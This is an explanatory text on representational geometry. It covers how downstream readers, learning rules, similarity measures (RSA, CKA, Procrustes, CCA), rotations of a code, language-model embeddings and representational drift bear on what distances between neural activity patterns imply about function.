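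Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, call directions at right angles to all of a reader's weight vectors "output-null". Most dimensions are output-null when a reader has far fewer outputs than inputs. If a reader computes 10 weighted sums from 1,000 neurons, at least 990 of the 1,000 dimensions do not affect its outputs, and a difference in a random direction has on average only 1 percent of its squared length in the other ten. Output-null directions can still be useful to the area itself. Motor cortex, for example, may use them to prepare a movement without starting it.

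We can infer more from a short distance than from a long one. If σ is the largest factor by which W stretches any direction, the functional distance is at most σ times the Euclidean distance. Two nearby patterns therefore produce similar outputs unless the weights are large, but distant patterns may also produce similar outputs. Functional distances are proportional to Euclidean distances for all patterns only if W stretches every direction equally, which requires at least as many outputs as neurons.

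### Readers that are not linear

Real neurons have thresholds and maximum firing rates, so their output is not just a weighted sum. For a nonlinear reader f, we can still approximate the effect of a small change δ with the local derivative J(h), a matrix that gives the slope of each output with respect to each input:

f(h + δ) − f(h) ≈ J(h)δ.

J(h) takes the place of W, but it varies with the starting pattern, so the same change can matter in one part of the space and not in another.

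Suppose a circuit's output depends on the activity x of one neuron through the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 2))). If x increases from 1.9 to 2.1, the output rises from 0.27 to 0.73. If x increases from 3 to 30, the output hardly changes, because it is already above 0.9999. The slope is 2.5 at x = 2 and about 0.0005 at x = 3. But the slope at one point doesn't predict the effect of a large change. It is almost zero at both x = 0 and x = 4, although the output rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between them. For a large change, we have to integrate the slope from the starting x to the final x.

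A small change can also have a large effect if it is spread over many neurons so that the effects add up. Suppose a reader has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1. Raising every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 moves the pattern a distance of 1 but changes the weighted sum by 100. A random change of the same length would typically alter the sum by about 1, so it would be much less likely to flip a decision that depends on whether the sum crosses a threshold.

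### A reader that is still learning

Now suppose that the reader's weights change with experience. Its output for pattern a is w · a, the weighted sum, and it should be some target t. A common learning rule is gradient descent, which shifts each weight in the direction that most reduces the error. For the error ½(t − w · a)², one step changes the weights by

Δw = η(t − w · a)a,

where η sets the size of the step. The new weights also apply to every other pattern. The output for b changes by

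Δw · b = η(t − w · a)(a · b).

The inner product a · b, which is found by multiplying the two patterns' activities neuron by neuron and adding the results, determines how much of what the circuit learns from a carries over to b. The change for b is (a · b)/(a · a) times the change for a.

With a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0, 1), b receives 80 percent of the change and c receives none. These patterns all have length 1, so the inner product depends only on the distance d between them, and the share is 1 − d²/2. This gives 0.8 for b, at a distance of 0.63 from a, and 0 for c, at 1.41. In this case, as people often assume, the reader treats similar patterns similarly without any training on the second one.

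Distance alone doesn't determine how much change a pattern receives if the patterns differ in length, though. A pattern at (8, 6) is 9.2 away from a but receives eight times as much change as a does. Shifting all the patterns together also affects the result. If both neurons fire ten extra spikes for every stimulus, a, b and c become (11, 10), (10.8, 10.6) and (10, 11). Their RDM is the same as before, but b now receives 102 percent of the change that a does, and c receives 99.5 percent. The reader generalises to every stimulus because the shared background activity dominates the inner products. A reader that first subtracts each neuron's average activity doesn't have this problem. If earlier layers are also learning, generalisation depends on the inner product of the two patterns' gradients with respect to all the weights, which distances in one layer may predict poorly.

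Carrying over what was learned is harmful when the right answers differ. Suppose the weights start at zero and the reader learns to answer 1 for a, with a step size that gets it there in one update. The output for b is then 0.8. If the reader next learns to answer −1 for b, the output for b has to fall by 1.8. The output for a falls by 80 percent as much, from 1 to −0.44, so the reader loses what it learned for a. If it had learned to answer −1 for c instead, the output for a would have stayed at 1.

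With repeated practice on both, the reader can learn to separate a from b, but it needs larger weights, (1, −3), which have a length of 3.16. For a and c, the weights (1, −1) are enough, with a length of 1.41. In general, producing an output difference of Δ between patterns a distance d apart requires weights of length at least Δ/d. Larger weights also amplify noise. If each neuron's activity varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the output has a standard deviation of 1.58 with the first set of weights and 0.71 with the second. So distance can still matter after learning, as long as large weights or noisy outputs cause problems for the circuit.

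No single geometry is best for every circuit that reads the code. Ostojic and Fusi describe a trade-off between flexibility and generalisation. If activity patterns are random and spread over many dimensions, a weighted sum of the activity can split the stimuli in very many ways, but learning the response to one stimulus reveals little about the responses to others. If all the patterns lie along one dimension that tracks the task, the circuit generalises well but can perform few other tasks.

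### Learning a concept from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, used this reasoning to predict how well a reader learns new categories. Their reader receives the activity patterns for a few pictures of each of two unfamiliar animals, such as coatis and numbats. It averages the patterns for each animal into a prototype, then assigns each new picture to the animal with the closer prototype.

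A single neuron can do this if its weights are the coati prototype minus the numbat prototype and its threshold is halfway between the two. One step of gradient descent on all the examples together produces weights proportional to this difference if the weights start at zero, the target is 1 for every coati and −1 for every numbat, and there are equally many of each.

They tested this reader on ResNet50, an image-recognition network trained on 1,000 categories of photographs, using 1,000 other categories the network had not been trained on. When the reader had to tell two of these new categories apart, it classified 98.6 percent of new pictures correctly after five examples of each category and 92.0 percent after one. With raw pixels or an untrained network, accuracy was about 50 to 65 percent. The trained network's activity patterns therefore already contained the structure the reader needed,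 so the reader could learn without any change to the network.

The theory treats the patterns for all pictures of a category as a cloud. For pictures from category a, the predicted error is the area under a standard normal curve beyond a signal-to-noise ratio whose main terms are

SNR = ½[S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(mD) + O_b/m + O_a).

S is the squared distance between the clouds' centres, relative to the size of cloud a. R_a and R_b are the sizes of the clouds, m is the number of examples, and D is the number of dimensions that cloud a spreads over. O_a and O_b measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the centres.

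Distance enters through S, but the other terms can matter just as much. Suppose S is 0.5, the clouds are equally large, neither varies along the line between the centres, and the reader sees one example of each category. Raising D from 25 to 100 then raises the ratio from 1.25 to 2.5 and cuts the error rate from about 11 percent of pictures to 0.6 percent, although the centres are no further apart. High dimension helps because a new picture's distances to the individual examples vary less. With D at 25 and five examples of each category, the error rate would be about 0.3 percent.

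The size term makes errors asymmetric. With one example of each flower, the reader recognised 87 percent of prairie gentians when the alternative was plumbago, but only 44 percent of plumbagos when the alternative was prairie gentian, which is worse than guessing. An RDM can't show this difference because the distance between two centres is the same in both directions.

The direction between two prototypes can matter more than how close each is to the true centre of its category. Sorscher and colleagues also built prototypes from the names of the new categories, by mapping a language model's patterns for words into the image network's space. These prototypes were usually further from the true centres than prototypes based on a single picture, but they gave slightly higher accuracy, at 93.4 percent, because pictures of the same category varied less along the line between two of them.

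Recordings from macaque monkeys also fit the theory. The researchers applied the reader to another group's recordings of 168 neurons in inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, responding to 64 kinds of object. With five examples, accuracy was 84 percent in IT and 69 percent in V4, and the formula predicted which pairs of objects would cause the most errors. A reader would need only a sample of the area's neurons. Sampling M neurons divides the ratio by √(1 + D/M). D is about 12 in the monkeys' IT, so 200 neurons keep 97 percent of the ratio.

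These results are strong evidence that the geometry is good enough for a simple reader to learn quickly. They don't show that a monkey's brain contains this reader, since the learning took place in a computer simulation. Nor can performance alone identify which part of the geometry is responsible. The image networks and the monkeys' visual areas had similar accuracy at corresponding stages, but V4 patterns spread over fewer dimensions than those in the matching network layers, which was offset by greater separation between categories. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found a similar contrast with human fMRI. Differences in accuracy across visual cortex mostly came from the distance between category centres, whereas in most network layers they came from dimension.

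*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) extends the same approach beyond objects, to learning new rules about how the parts of an image relate to one another. It again finds that error falls when the clouds for two rules lie further apart, spread over more dimensions, or vary less along the line between their centres.

### What similarity between two systems implies about their readers

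Researchers often use distances to compare two systems rather than two patterns. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) worked out what a high similarity score implies about the information a circuit could decode from each system.

They begin with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA that is popular for comparing artificial networks. To compute it, we subtract each unit's average activity over the stimuli and then calculate the inner product between the patterns for every pair of stimuli. This gives a table K_X for one system and K_Y for the other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

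CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖).

Here Tr(K_X K_Y) is the sum of the products of matching entries of K_X and K_Y, and ‖K_X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K_X.

CKA is a geometric comparison that can also be derived from decoders. Suppose a task assigns each stimulus a target number, and let z be the list of targets. Each system's decoder has weights that maximize the alignment between its outputs and z, minus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights. Up to a constant, the best decoder's outputs are K_X z for the first system and K_Y z for the second. Multiplying the two outputs for each stimulus and summing the results measures how well the decoders agree on the task. If the targets for different stimuli are uncorrelated across tasks and equally variable, the average agreement is Tr(K_X K_Y). Dividing this by the strength of each system's outputs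 gives CKA.

So a high CKA means that decoders for the two systems tend to produce similar outputs, averaged over tasks. It may not say much about any particular task. Compare the cat, dog and truck patterns, which lie on a line, with a second system in which the three are equally far apart, at the corners of a triangle. The CKA between them is 0.71. The agreement on individual tasks, measured as the cosine between the decoders' outputs, varies widely:

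| Task | Targets for cat, dog, truck | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate animals from the truck | 1, 1, −2 | 0.97 |
| Separate the cat from the dog | 1, −1, 0 | 0.24 |
| Set the dog apart from the other two | 3, −4, 1 | none |

In the last task, the first system's decoder outputs zero for everything because the dog lies on the line between the cat and the truck, so any weighted sum gives it a value between theirs. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all tasks, which would reveal such failures, but the usual scores are averages.

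Procrustes distance compares the patterns themselves. We rotate and reflect one system's whole arrangement of patterns until it fits the other's as closely as possible, and then measure the remaining distance. When the total variance of each system is scaled to 1, the squared Procrustes distance P² ranges from 0 to 2. Harvey and colleagues prove that the average squared disagreement between the decoders, E, then satisfies

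P⁴/R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R is the effective number of dimensions over which K_X and K_Y differ and is at least 2. If the Procrustes distance is small, the decoders have to agree closely on average. The reverse holds only when R is small. When the systems differ a little in each of many dimensions, they can have a large Procrustes distance while their decoders hardly disagree.

For example, suppose that half of each system's variance lies along one dimension that the two systems share, and the other half is spread evenly over 50 dimensions that they don't share. P² is then 1, halfway up its scale, but CKA is 0.98. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that CKA adds up the squares of the strengths of the shared dimensions, while Procrustes adds up the strengths themselves, so CKA gives much more weight to the strongest. The paper also proves that an almost perfect CKA guarantees a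 low Procrustes error, but with 100 unshared dimensions across the two systems, 0.98 is evidently not close enough to perfect.

A small disagreement between decoders can also be misleading, because their outputs may just be weak. Suppose two systems each spread their variance evenly over 25 dimensions and share none of them. P² is at its maximum of 2, but E is only 0.08 because the outputs have an average squared size of 0.04 in each system. CKA divides by the strength of the outputs, so it is 0, as it should be when the outputs have nothing in common.

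### Changing the assumptions

These results depend on how the decoder is penalized for large weights. Harvey and colleagues consider two penalties, one on the activity of the output neuron, which could reflect the energy it uses, and one on the squared length of the weight vector, which could reflect the resources needed to maintain strong synapses. Using only the second penalty gives CKA. Using only the first gives a version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums in the two systems that correlate as strongly as possible. Using both gives the measure GULP.

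The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. For the two systems that share one strong dimension and differ in 50 weak ones, CKA is 0.98, but the CCA score is 1/51, or about 0.02. A decoder with no penalty on large weights amplifies the weak dimensions until they count as much as the strong one. Since we rarely know how heavily strong synapses are penalized relative to activity in a brain area, we can't say which score better describes the circuits that read from it.

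The argument so far also assumes that a reader can draw on every neuron. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) prove that, with simple Gaussian noise, the inner products between patterns determine how well such a reader can decode any feature, as well as how well it can tell two stimuli apart. They add that this fails for a reader connected to only some of the neurons. Suppose two stimuli differ by five spikes in one neuron, or by one spike in each of 25 neurons. The distance is 5 in both cases. But if a reader is connected to only five of the 25 neurons, it receives a difference of 2.24 when the spikes are spread out, and either 5 or 0 when they are all in one neuron, depending on whether it is connected to that neuron. Real neurons receive input from a small part of an area, so this is a serious limitation, although simulations by Sorscher and colleagues suggest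 that a few hundred neurons may be enough when the information is widely spread.

The assumption that readers are linear also matters. In the example with the line and the triangle, no weighted sum could separate the dog on the line from both the cat and the truck, but a neuron that fires only when a weighted sum falls within a middle range could. A reader built from such neurons could use the line for every task that the triangle supports. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) generalises this point by defining similarity relative to the set of functions a reader can compute, so two systems that differ for a limited reader can be equivalent for a more flexible one.

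They also show that two systems with the same information about the input can support the same tasks, but that supporting the same task doesn't require the same information. For example, two systems might both separate animals from vehicles, while one keeps an animal's colour and the other its size. The result allows the circuit reading the code to be arbitrarily complex, so two systems can have the same information even if their distances differ. A difference in geometry is therefore not enough to infer a difference in function.

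A more direct test is stitching, in which researchers train a layer to translate one network's patterns into another's and check whether the second network's later layers still perform the task. Almudévar and Ortega argue that the translation has to work in both directions. Within a single network, one layer's patterns can always be translated perfectly into the next layer's, but the next layer may have lost details that no translation back can recover.

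Assuming uncorrelated targets also means assuming that a task is as likely to give the cat and the dog opposite answers as the same one. That isn't true for most animals. If an animal has to run from cats and dogs but not from trucks, the agreement of 0.97 is far more relevant to it than the average of 0.71. Harvey and colleagues sketch a remedy in which similar stimuli tend to have similar targets, with a parameter that controls how similar, but they leave most of the analysis to future work. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) develops a theory for readers that learn tasks with a common underlying structure. In macaque recordings, the errors it predicted closely matched those of trained readers for each of eight object categories.

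A comparison also covers only the stimuli used to make it. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and encouraged the hidden units in some of them to specialise in particular digits. On ordinary digits, all the networks were about 98.5 percent accurate. Ordinary and specialised networks both had an average CKA of 0.976 when compared with ordinary networks, and their RSA and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly either. But on heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were 31.8 percent accurate and the specialised ones 28.2 percent, a small difference that was not apparent from the scores on ordinary digits.

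## Rotating a code: what stays the same and what breaks

A rotation can change the activity of every neuron without changing any distance between activity patterns. RSA can't detect such a change, even though the circuit that reads the code may stop working. Stretching the code along one axis can change which patterns are neighbours without changing any output.

### A perfect match and a broken reader

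Let R be the matrix of a rotation. Every rotation satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves all patterns as they are. The squared distance between two rotated patterns a and b is therefore

‖Ra − Rb‖² = (a − b)ᵀRᵀR(a − b) = ‖a − b‖².

For the same reason, rotation preserves inner products, and therefore lengths, angles and cosine distances. So it leaves every entry of a Euclidean or cosine RDM unchanged.

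Correlation distance is an exception, because the average it subtracts from each pattern depends on the axes. A quarter turn moves the cat, the dog and the truck from (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 5) to (−1, 4), (−2, 3) and (−5, 0), where negative numbers mean activity below some baseline. Activity now rises from the first neuron to the second in all three patterns, so the correlation distance between the cat and the truck falls from 2 to 0.

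Suppose a reader has weights (1, 0) and fires if its weighted sum exceeds 0.5. The pattern A = (1, 0) gives a sum of 1 and B = (0, 1) gives 0, so the reader fires only for A. Rotating the code a quarter turn anticlockwise moves A to (0, 1) and B to (−1, 0). The distance between them is still 1.41, and RSA would show a perfect match between the old and new codes however many other patterns we included. But A now gives a sum of 0 and B gives −1, so the reader fires for neither.

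A quarter turn clockwise is arguably worse, because A moves to (0, −1), B moves to (1, 0), and the reader fires for B instead of A. The RDM is again the same.

Rotating the reader's weights along with the code restores the original output, because (Rw)·(Ra) = w·a. After the anticlockwise turn, a reader with weights (0, 1) outputs 1 for A and 0 for B, as the original reader did.

Whether RSA should ignore rotations depends on the comparison. Two people's brains developed separately, and each person's later areas presumably learned to read that person's own code. So a difference between the two codes that later areas could adjust to is no reason to think the codes work differently. But when we compare one brain before and after an injury, or one network before and after an edit, the later stages that read the code may not have changed. RSA can then show a perfect match between the two codes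 even though the system no longer works.

### Stretching a code without changing its outputs

We now add a third pattern, C = (3, 0), and stretch the second axis tenfold, which moves B to (0, 10). The original reader's outputs don't change, because its weights are (1, 0) and the second neuron has no effect on it.

| | Before stretching | After stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's sums for A, B, C | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 0, 3 |
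| Distance from A to B | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| Distance from A to C | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from B to C | 3.16 | 10.44 |
| A's nearest neighbour | B | C |

The rank correlation between the two RDMs is only 0.5, although nothing has changed for the reader.

A reader that also uses the second neuron can get the same sums after the stretch if its weights change. With weights (2, 1), it gets 2, 1 and 6 from the original patterns, and with weights (2, 0.1), it gets the same sums from the stretched ones. In general, if an invertible matrix M transforms the patterns, changing the weights from w to (M⁻¹)ᵀw preserves every weighted sum. For the same reason, many different sets of weights make a deep linear network compute the same function.

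So two codes can have the same distances and still function differently. They can also function the same with different distances, but only once the readout has finished learning, because stretching a code changes the inner products that control generalisation.

### Which metric is the right one?

If distances can change without affecting the outputs, we need some reason to prefer one set of distances to another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that anyone who makes a claim about a representation should specify which changes count as mere redescription. Allowing more changes leaves fewer things to make claims about:

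| Changes that count as redescription | Some quantities that survive them |
|---|---|
| Rotations and shifts | Distances, Procrustes distance |
| The same, plus scaling all axes equally | Angles between directions, nearest neighbours, CKA |
| Any invertible linear change, plus shifts | Number of dimensions, CCA |

They add that researchers can't choose freely among these, because a network's design partly determines the choice. If two settings of the weights compute the same function, a quantity that differs between them isn't a property of that function.

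Their main example is attention in transformers, the networks behind most current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a query for each token and a key for each earlier token. The inner product of query and key determines how much the later token takes from the earlier one. Suppose two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Dividing the second number in every key by 10 and multiplying the second number in every query by 10 leaves all the inner products unchanged, but the cosine between the two keys becomes 0.98. If we instead multiply the second number in the original keys by 10 and divide the second number in the original queries by 10, the inner products are still unchanged, but the cosine becomes −0.98.

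This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using the cosines between stored keys to decide which tokens to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute exactly the same function. They dispute only that these cosines can explain what the model computes, not that the method works in practice. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to the token's position, which limits the ways the keys can change without affecting what the model computes, but still allows some.

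Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in models that recommend products. These models predict how much a user will like an item from the inner product of two learned vectors. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. With one form of penalty, rescaling the axes changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. Another form fixes the scales and therefore the cosines, but the cosines then partly reflect the choice of penalty, which the engineers may have made for unrelated reasons.

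Language models have a similar freedom at their output. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) write λ(x) for the model's final activity pattern for a text x, and γ(y) for a vector of weights that the model stores for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). For any invertible matrix M and fixed vector β, changing every γ(y) to Mγ(y) + β and every λ(x) to (M⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because β contributes the same factor for every word, which cancels. Training scores the model only on these probabilities, so it doesn't favor one inner product over another. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from this result and uses the freedom to put texts and words into one shared space.

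Park, Choe and Veitch therefore choose an inner product by adding a principle. Two concepts should be at right angles if they can vary independently, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They assume that learning one such concept's value for a randomly chosen word in the vocabulary reveals nothing about the other's. This leads to the causal inner product,

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

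where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. It has the same value after any invertible linear change, because the covariance changes in a way that cancels M. The principle doesn't quite determine the formula, though. It leaves one free number for each dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without claiming a reason for that choice.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mostly between related concepts, such as different verb forms. They also used the formula to convert a direction from "king" to "queen" among the word vectors into one they could add to λ(x). Adding it for the text "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word.

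The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the same transformation to categories that should not be at right angles, such as joy and sadness, and to random collections of words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both came out nearly at right angles, as did concepts in a model with random, untrained word vectors.

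One reason is that multiplying by the inverse covariance evens out the spread of the vectors in every direction, which tends to push them apart. With as many dimensions as independent vectors, it can put them all exactly at right angles. Similarly, evening out the spread of the three patterns A, B and C puts them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, whether or not they have been stretched. The resulting distances don't depend on the stretch, but they are all equal, so they don't distinguish the patterns. The other reason is that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for d = 2,000.

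A near-zero value therefore needs to be compared with a baseline before it is taken as a sign that a model separates two concepts. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) interprets near-zero values this way for concepts across languages. The larger values between related concepts and the successful change from "king" to "queen" are harder to dismiss. But that change, like the result with the vector from countries to their capitals, shows only that a direction affects the output.

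Some of the same researchers later took a more direct approach. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two patterns should count as close if they lead to similar output probabilities. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Changes that preserve the outputs can't affect this measure, though it isn't quite a distance because it can depend on which pattern comes first.

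This distance can differ greatly from Euclidean distance, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, like the S-shaped response of the nonlinear reader. The halfway point between two patterns also depends on whether we average the patterns or the probabilities they produce. Suppose one text gives probabilities of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10 to pictures of a black dog, a white dog and a black-and-white dog, and another text gives 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. Averaging the two activity patterns is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each picture's two probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which raises the black-and-white dog to 0.35. Averaging the probabilities leaves it at 0.10. Park, Nief and colleagues saw this difference in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

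The choice of distance measure also affects steering. If we want to turn "father" into "mother" after "He is my", moving the pattern the shortest Euclidean distance may also make an unrelated word such as "friend" more likely. They derived a method that minimises the divergence instead, and it changed unrelated outputs less in a language model and in CLIP. However, the method requires an exact description of how the next stage turns the pattern into probabilities. This is available for a model's final layer, but they leave earlier layers to future work.

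We rarely have that kind of knowledge about brains. Researchers who study them often measure distance relative to noise, using √((a − b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − b)), where Σ is the noise covariance. If stretching an axis stretches the noise equally, this distance stays the same, and so does the best decoder's ability to tell a from b. But the distance measures only what a decoder could extract, and it is undefined for a network without noise.

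### Why some axes are special

Treating all rotations as equivalent assumes that no set of axes matters more than another. In networks and brains, though, each unit has its own axis, and several processes act on each unit separately.

One of these is the nonlinearity. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units pass the input patterns (0, 1) and (0, 2) through unchanged. But if the patterns are first rotated a quarter turn, they become (−1, 0) and (−2, 0), and the units output (0, 0) for both. No later layer can then tell them apart. A rotation is therefore harmless if it comes after the nonlinearity and the next layer undoes it, but usually not if it comes before.

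We can still apply the stretch that changed A's nearest neighbour in a ReLU network without changing what the network computes. If we multiply a unit's input by 10, its output is also 10 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 restores the original function. A commenter on the essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* notes that, apart from special cases, reordering and rescaling units are the only ways to change the representation in these networks while keeping their function the same.

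The training method can also single out axes. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of steepest descent, whichever axes we use. The optimiser Adam scales each weight's step separately. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the first step follows the direction of steepest descent. Where training ends can therefore depend on the axes.

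Penalties on large weights, by contrast, can settle the scale. Suppose a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the output the same but raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 100.01, so training with a penalty on that sum favours the original scale. Effects like this may make the distances in trained networks reproducible, even if the finished network could work equally well with different distances. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular trained network is a fact about that network, but they want evidence that it recurs across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion.

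Activity and connections also use a brain's resources, and rotating a code can increase both. Rotating A by 45 degrees changes it from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). Two neurons are then active instead of one, total activity is 41 percent higher, and the reader needs a connection to both neurons. With 100 neurons, randomly rotating a pattern with one active neuron spreads activity over nearly all of them and raises the total size of their responses about eightfold. A reader that needed one connection now needs about 100.

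If such pressures are strong, separately trained systems might settle on similar axes. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this by pairing the units of different networks according to how they respond. They gradually rotated a network's patterns from its original axes towards random ones, comparing the match with other networks as they went. The original axes aligned better than chance, including for networks with different designs and training data.

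Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report similar agreement in axes between individuals' brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. These axes also needed fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring, and they improved generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The shared axes are evidence that RSA discards something systematic, since two systems can have equal distances without sharing axes. They also found that measuring the alignment of axes separated models of the brain that were hard to distinguish with standard measures.

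But agreement above chance can be far from complete. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) compared separately trained networks neuron by neuron and found that they did not converge on one set of axes. It also found that after a layer was randomly rotated, retraining the later layers did not fully undo the damage. So the axes seem to matter within a nonlinear network, but different networks can do equally well with somewhat different axes.

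### Rotating a transformer exactly

Transformers are unusual in having a large part that engineers can rotate without any loss. Each layer reads from a shared activity pattern, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Before reading, many transformers divide the pattern h by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation R doesn't change that number, so normalising Rh gives R times the normalised h. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ, each layer receives the same input as before and the model's outputs are identical, apart from rounding.

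Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this to compress language models. They rotated the stream so that the first axes carried most of the variation, then deleted the last ones. A LLaMA-2 model with 70 billion parameters kept 99 percent of its original performance on a set of benchmark tasks after they removed up to 25 percent of its parameters. The whole loss came from the deletion, because the rotation didn't reduce performance. Some transformers also subtract the average over units when they normalise, the same operation that makes correlation distance depend on the axes. For these models, Ashkboos and colleagues first had to move the subtraction into the weights.

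This is a large-scale version of the repaired example with A and B, because the code and all of its readers rotate together. The rotation doesn't change an RDM of the stream, but a decoder fitted to the original model would probably fail on the rotated one.

Stretching one axis of the residual stream, however, would change the root mean square by different amounts for different patterns, and fixed weights can't generally correct for that. Distances in the residual stream are therefore more closely tied to how the model works than distances between keys are. The wider freedom that Park, Choe and Veitch describe applies to the output step considered on its own.

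### Codes that drift

Something like a slow rotation may happen naturally in the brain. In several brain areas, the responses of individual neurons change over days or weeks even though the animal's behaviour doesn't. Researchers call this representational drift.

Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded for up to two years from motor and nearby brain areas in monkeys reaching for targets. Decoders fitted directly to the recorded neurons on one day performed much worse on later days. When the researchers used a linear map to align the main patterns of shared activity across days, they could decode the movements reliably throughout. But the electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so some of the change was in which neurons the researchers could observe. The neurons that receive this activity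 in the monkey's brain wouldn't have had to adjust to that part of the change.

Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed fMRI responses to natural scenes that people viewed in many sessions over many months. A model that predicted responses from the images worked less well the further apart the sessions were, but the geometry, measured as the dissimilarities between responses to different images, did not change. They suggest that later areas may be able to read a stable representation from a drifting one.

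The preserved distances make this possible but don't explain it. In the example with A and B, an anticlockwise rotation of more than 60 degrees stops the reader from firing for A. If the code turned by 2 degrees a day, a fixed reader would fail after a month, even though the RDM stayed the same. A reader that kept learning would have to correct only 2 degrees of error each day. Alternatively, the drift might occur mainly in directions that the readers ignore, and then they wouldn't have to change. We can't distinguish these explanations using only an RDM of the drifting area, so we would also need to measure the readers or disturb their learning.

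### Are neighbours enough?

The exact distances between patterns may contain more detail than the brain needs, and it may only matter which patterns are neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, give two reasons to think so. Very small distances are hard to tell from noise, and once two patterns are far enough apart for a reader to distinguish them perfectly, moving them further apart doesn't help. They compare this to a storage room, where related things need to be together but unrelated things can be separated in many ways.

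Their method, topological RSA, replaces each distance d in an RDM with

- 0 if d is at most a lower threshold l;
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d lies between l and an upper threshold u;
- 1 if d is at least u.

With l = 2 and u = 5, the distances among the cat, the dog and the truck change from 1.41, 4.24 and 5.66 to 0, 0.75 and 1. Moving the truck further from the cat would no longer change the cat-truck entry. If l and u are almost equal, the table shows little more than whether two patterns are neighbours.

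Another variant measures the shortest path from one pattern to another through intermediate neighbours. If 40 patterns lie along a loop shaped like an 8, the ordinary distances are nearly the same whether the strands touch at the crossing or narrowly miss each other. But if they touch, paths can switch strands there, which makes many of the shortest paths much shorter.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether the simplified tables can still be used to identify brain areas. They used fMRI data from eight areas, ranging from V1 to the anterior temporal lobe, in 24 people who had looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. They compared each area's table in one person with the tables for all eight areas averaged across the other people, and looked for the closest match. After replacing the distances with their ranks, they identified areas best by treating the smallest 40 percent as equal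 and the largest 35 percent as equal. But tables that mainly recorded neighbourhoods did not differ significantly in accuracy from tables close to the full RDM (p = 0.43). Tables that recorded only very close neighbours did worse than both.

They then repeated the test on ten copies of an image-recognition network, each trained from different random starting weights, and tried to identify the layers. The two kinds of table again performed similarly when there was little noise. When the distances were noisier, the fuller tables did better, even though the topological method is meant to suppress noise. They conclude that topological descriptions match ordinary RSA at these tasks but don't beat it, and they don't recommend replacing distances in general.

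The results suggest that much of the detail in an RDM is unnecessary for recognising an area. They don't show what the area's readers need, because an area can be recognisable by features that no reader uses. Stretching can also change neighbourhoods as well as distances. A's nearest neighbour changed from B to C while the reader's outputs stayed the same.

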